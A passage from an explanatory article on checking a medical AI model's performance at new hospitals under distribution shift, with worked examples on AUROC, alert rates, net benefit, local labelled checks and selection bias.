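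*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods generally assume that patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of disease at every site. Suppose a new hospital sees patients at an earlier stage, when the same scan is half as likely to indicate disease. The true accuracy would change even if the scans, the model's confidences and the estimated accuracy stayed the same. Collecting more unlabelled scans wouldn't reveal the change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for methods that output a set of possible diagnoses. It shows that without some restriction on how the sites differ, unlabelled data can't reveal which patients have which diagnosis.

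Choosing between models is easier than estimating how good they are. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without labels. Its highest rank correlation was 0.943, which means that only two adjacent models were in the wrong order. All six could still be below a hospital's minimum standard. Rankings may also depend on a stable mix of cases. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found that one score identified the best model for blood-cell images when the cell types were balanced, but consistently failed when they were not.

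### The same AUROC with different alerts

A forecast can correctly predict one metric at a new site and still miss a failure that the metric doesn't measure. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.93 at three hospitals, each with 1,000 patients. At Hospital L, the model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it at its chosen threshold. The percentages are the same at Hospital M, but far fewer patients there have the disease. Hospital N has as many patients with the disease as L, but its different laboratory equipment lowers every patient's score by half a standard deviation.

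| Hospital | Patients with disease | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% | 0.88 |
| M | 20 | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% | 0.90 |
| N | 200 | 127 | 30 | 73 | 81% | 0.90 |

At M, six out of seven alerts are false. At N, the model misses nearly twice as many cases as at L. Accuracy is slightly higher at both than at L, so neither AUROC nor accuracy would reveal these problems.

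Net benefit shows the difference between L and M. It subtracts false alerts from true ones, after weighting each false alert by the harm it does. If staff would accept up to four false alerts for each true one, a false alert counts as a quarter. Net benefit per 1,000 patients is then 160 − 80/4, or 140, at L and 16 − 98/4, or −8.5, at M. M would be better off with no alerts. The ADNEX guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, lists a measure of this kind as essential to report.

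Hospital M could have seen its problem coming. If sensitivity and specificity carry over, the share of alerts that are right depends only on the local disease rate:

share right = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

Hospital N's problem is harder to spot. Staff could notice without any labels that its model raises 157 alerts per 1,000 patients instead of 240, but a model working normally would also raise 157 if only about 8% of patients had the disease. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to find out how many patients are ill.

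A problem like N's appears in *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, which fixed a model's threshold on data from one hospital group and tested it on others. Two of these had almost equal AUROCs, 0.864 and 0.861, but sensitivity was 0.737 at the first and 0.656 at the second. Specificity was higher at the second site, 0.900 compared with 0.861, as it would be if scores were generally lower there. The autism-screening model probably had a similar weakness at some of its new sites.

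### A local check on 200 patients

The direct remedy is to label some local cases. Suppose a seventh hospital draws 200 patients at random, establishes their diagnoses, and finds that the model is right for 164 of them, an accuracy of 0.82. It can combine this with the forecast from the other six hospitals, weighting each of the two estimates by 1 divided by its variance.

On the logit scale, the forecast has a mean of 1.825 and a standard deviation of 0.578, so its weight is 1/0.334, or 3.0. The local result has a logit of 1.516 and a weight of 200 × 0.82 × 0.18, or 29.5. The updated mean is

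(3.0 × 1.825 + 29.5 × 1.516) / (3.0 + 29.5) = 1.544

which is an accuracy of 0.82. The updated standard deviation is 1/√32.5, or 0.175. (This treats the forecast as a normal distribution, which makes little difference here.) The table shows the update for this result and two others.

| Local result | Updated accuracy | 95% interval | Chance that true accuracy is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.86 | 0.55 to 0.97 | 24% |
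| 150 of 200 right (0.75) | 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.81 | 93% |
| 164 of 200 right (0.82) | 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.87 | 18% |
| 176 of 200 right (0.88) | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.2% |

In two of the three cases, the local sample leaves little doubt about whether the model meets the minimum accuracy of 0.80. In the third, with 164 right, the interval is far narrower than before, but the risk of failure has hardly changed because the measured accuracy of 0.82 is so close to the minimum. If the measured accuracy stayed at 0.82, the hospital would need about 1,500 labelled patients for the whole interval to lie above 0.80.

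The local result gets about ten times the weight of the forecast. Hospitals vary so much that the test on 6,200 patients at six hospitals provides only as much information about the new site as about 20 local patients would. If Hospital F were irrelevant to the new site, the other five would provide as much information as about 70 local patients. Past results matter most when a hospital can label only a few dozen cases or has not yet labeled any.

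These forecasts fail if the labelled patients are a biased selection. Hospitals often know the diagnosis only for patients whose doctors ordered a particular test. If a model is right for 90% of those patients and 74% of the rest, even a very large sample of tested patients will give an estimate of about 90%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied this problem by testing a model from one intensive-care hospital on patients from others. When the patients differed between hospitals and testing was also selective, correcting for only one of these could give a misleading estimate. For outcomes that develop slowly, such as dementia, even an unbiased sample may take years to label.

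Unlabelled patients can make an estimate from a small labelled sample more precise. Suppose a site has 10,000 patients, 200 of them labelled, and the model's average confidence over all of them is 0.90. Among the labelled patients, average confidence is 0.89 but accuracy is only 0.82. Confidence is about 0.07 too high, so the corrected estimate of accuracy across all 10,000 is 0.83. The gain in precision is largest when confidence is a good guide to which predictions are right. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea to sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and AUROC, though its real-data example concerns wine quality.

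A sample large enough to estimate accuracy may be much too small to estimate sensitivity. If 10% of the 200 patients have the disease, sensitivity depends on only 20 people. If the model catches 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.92. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, which would mean labelling about 1,000 patients at this hospital. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate the number needed for a particular model and setting instead of relying on this rule.
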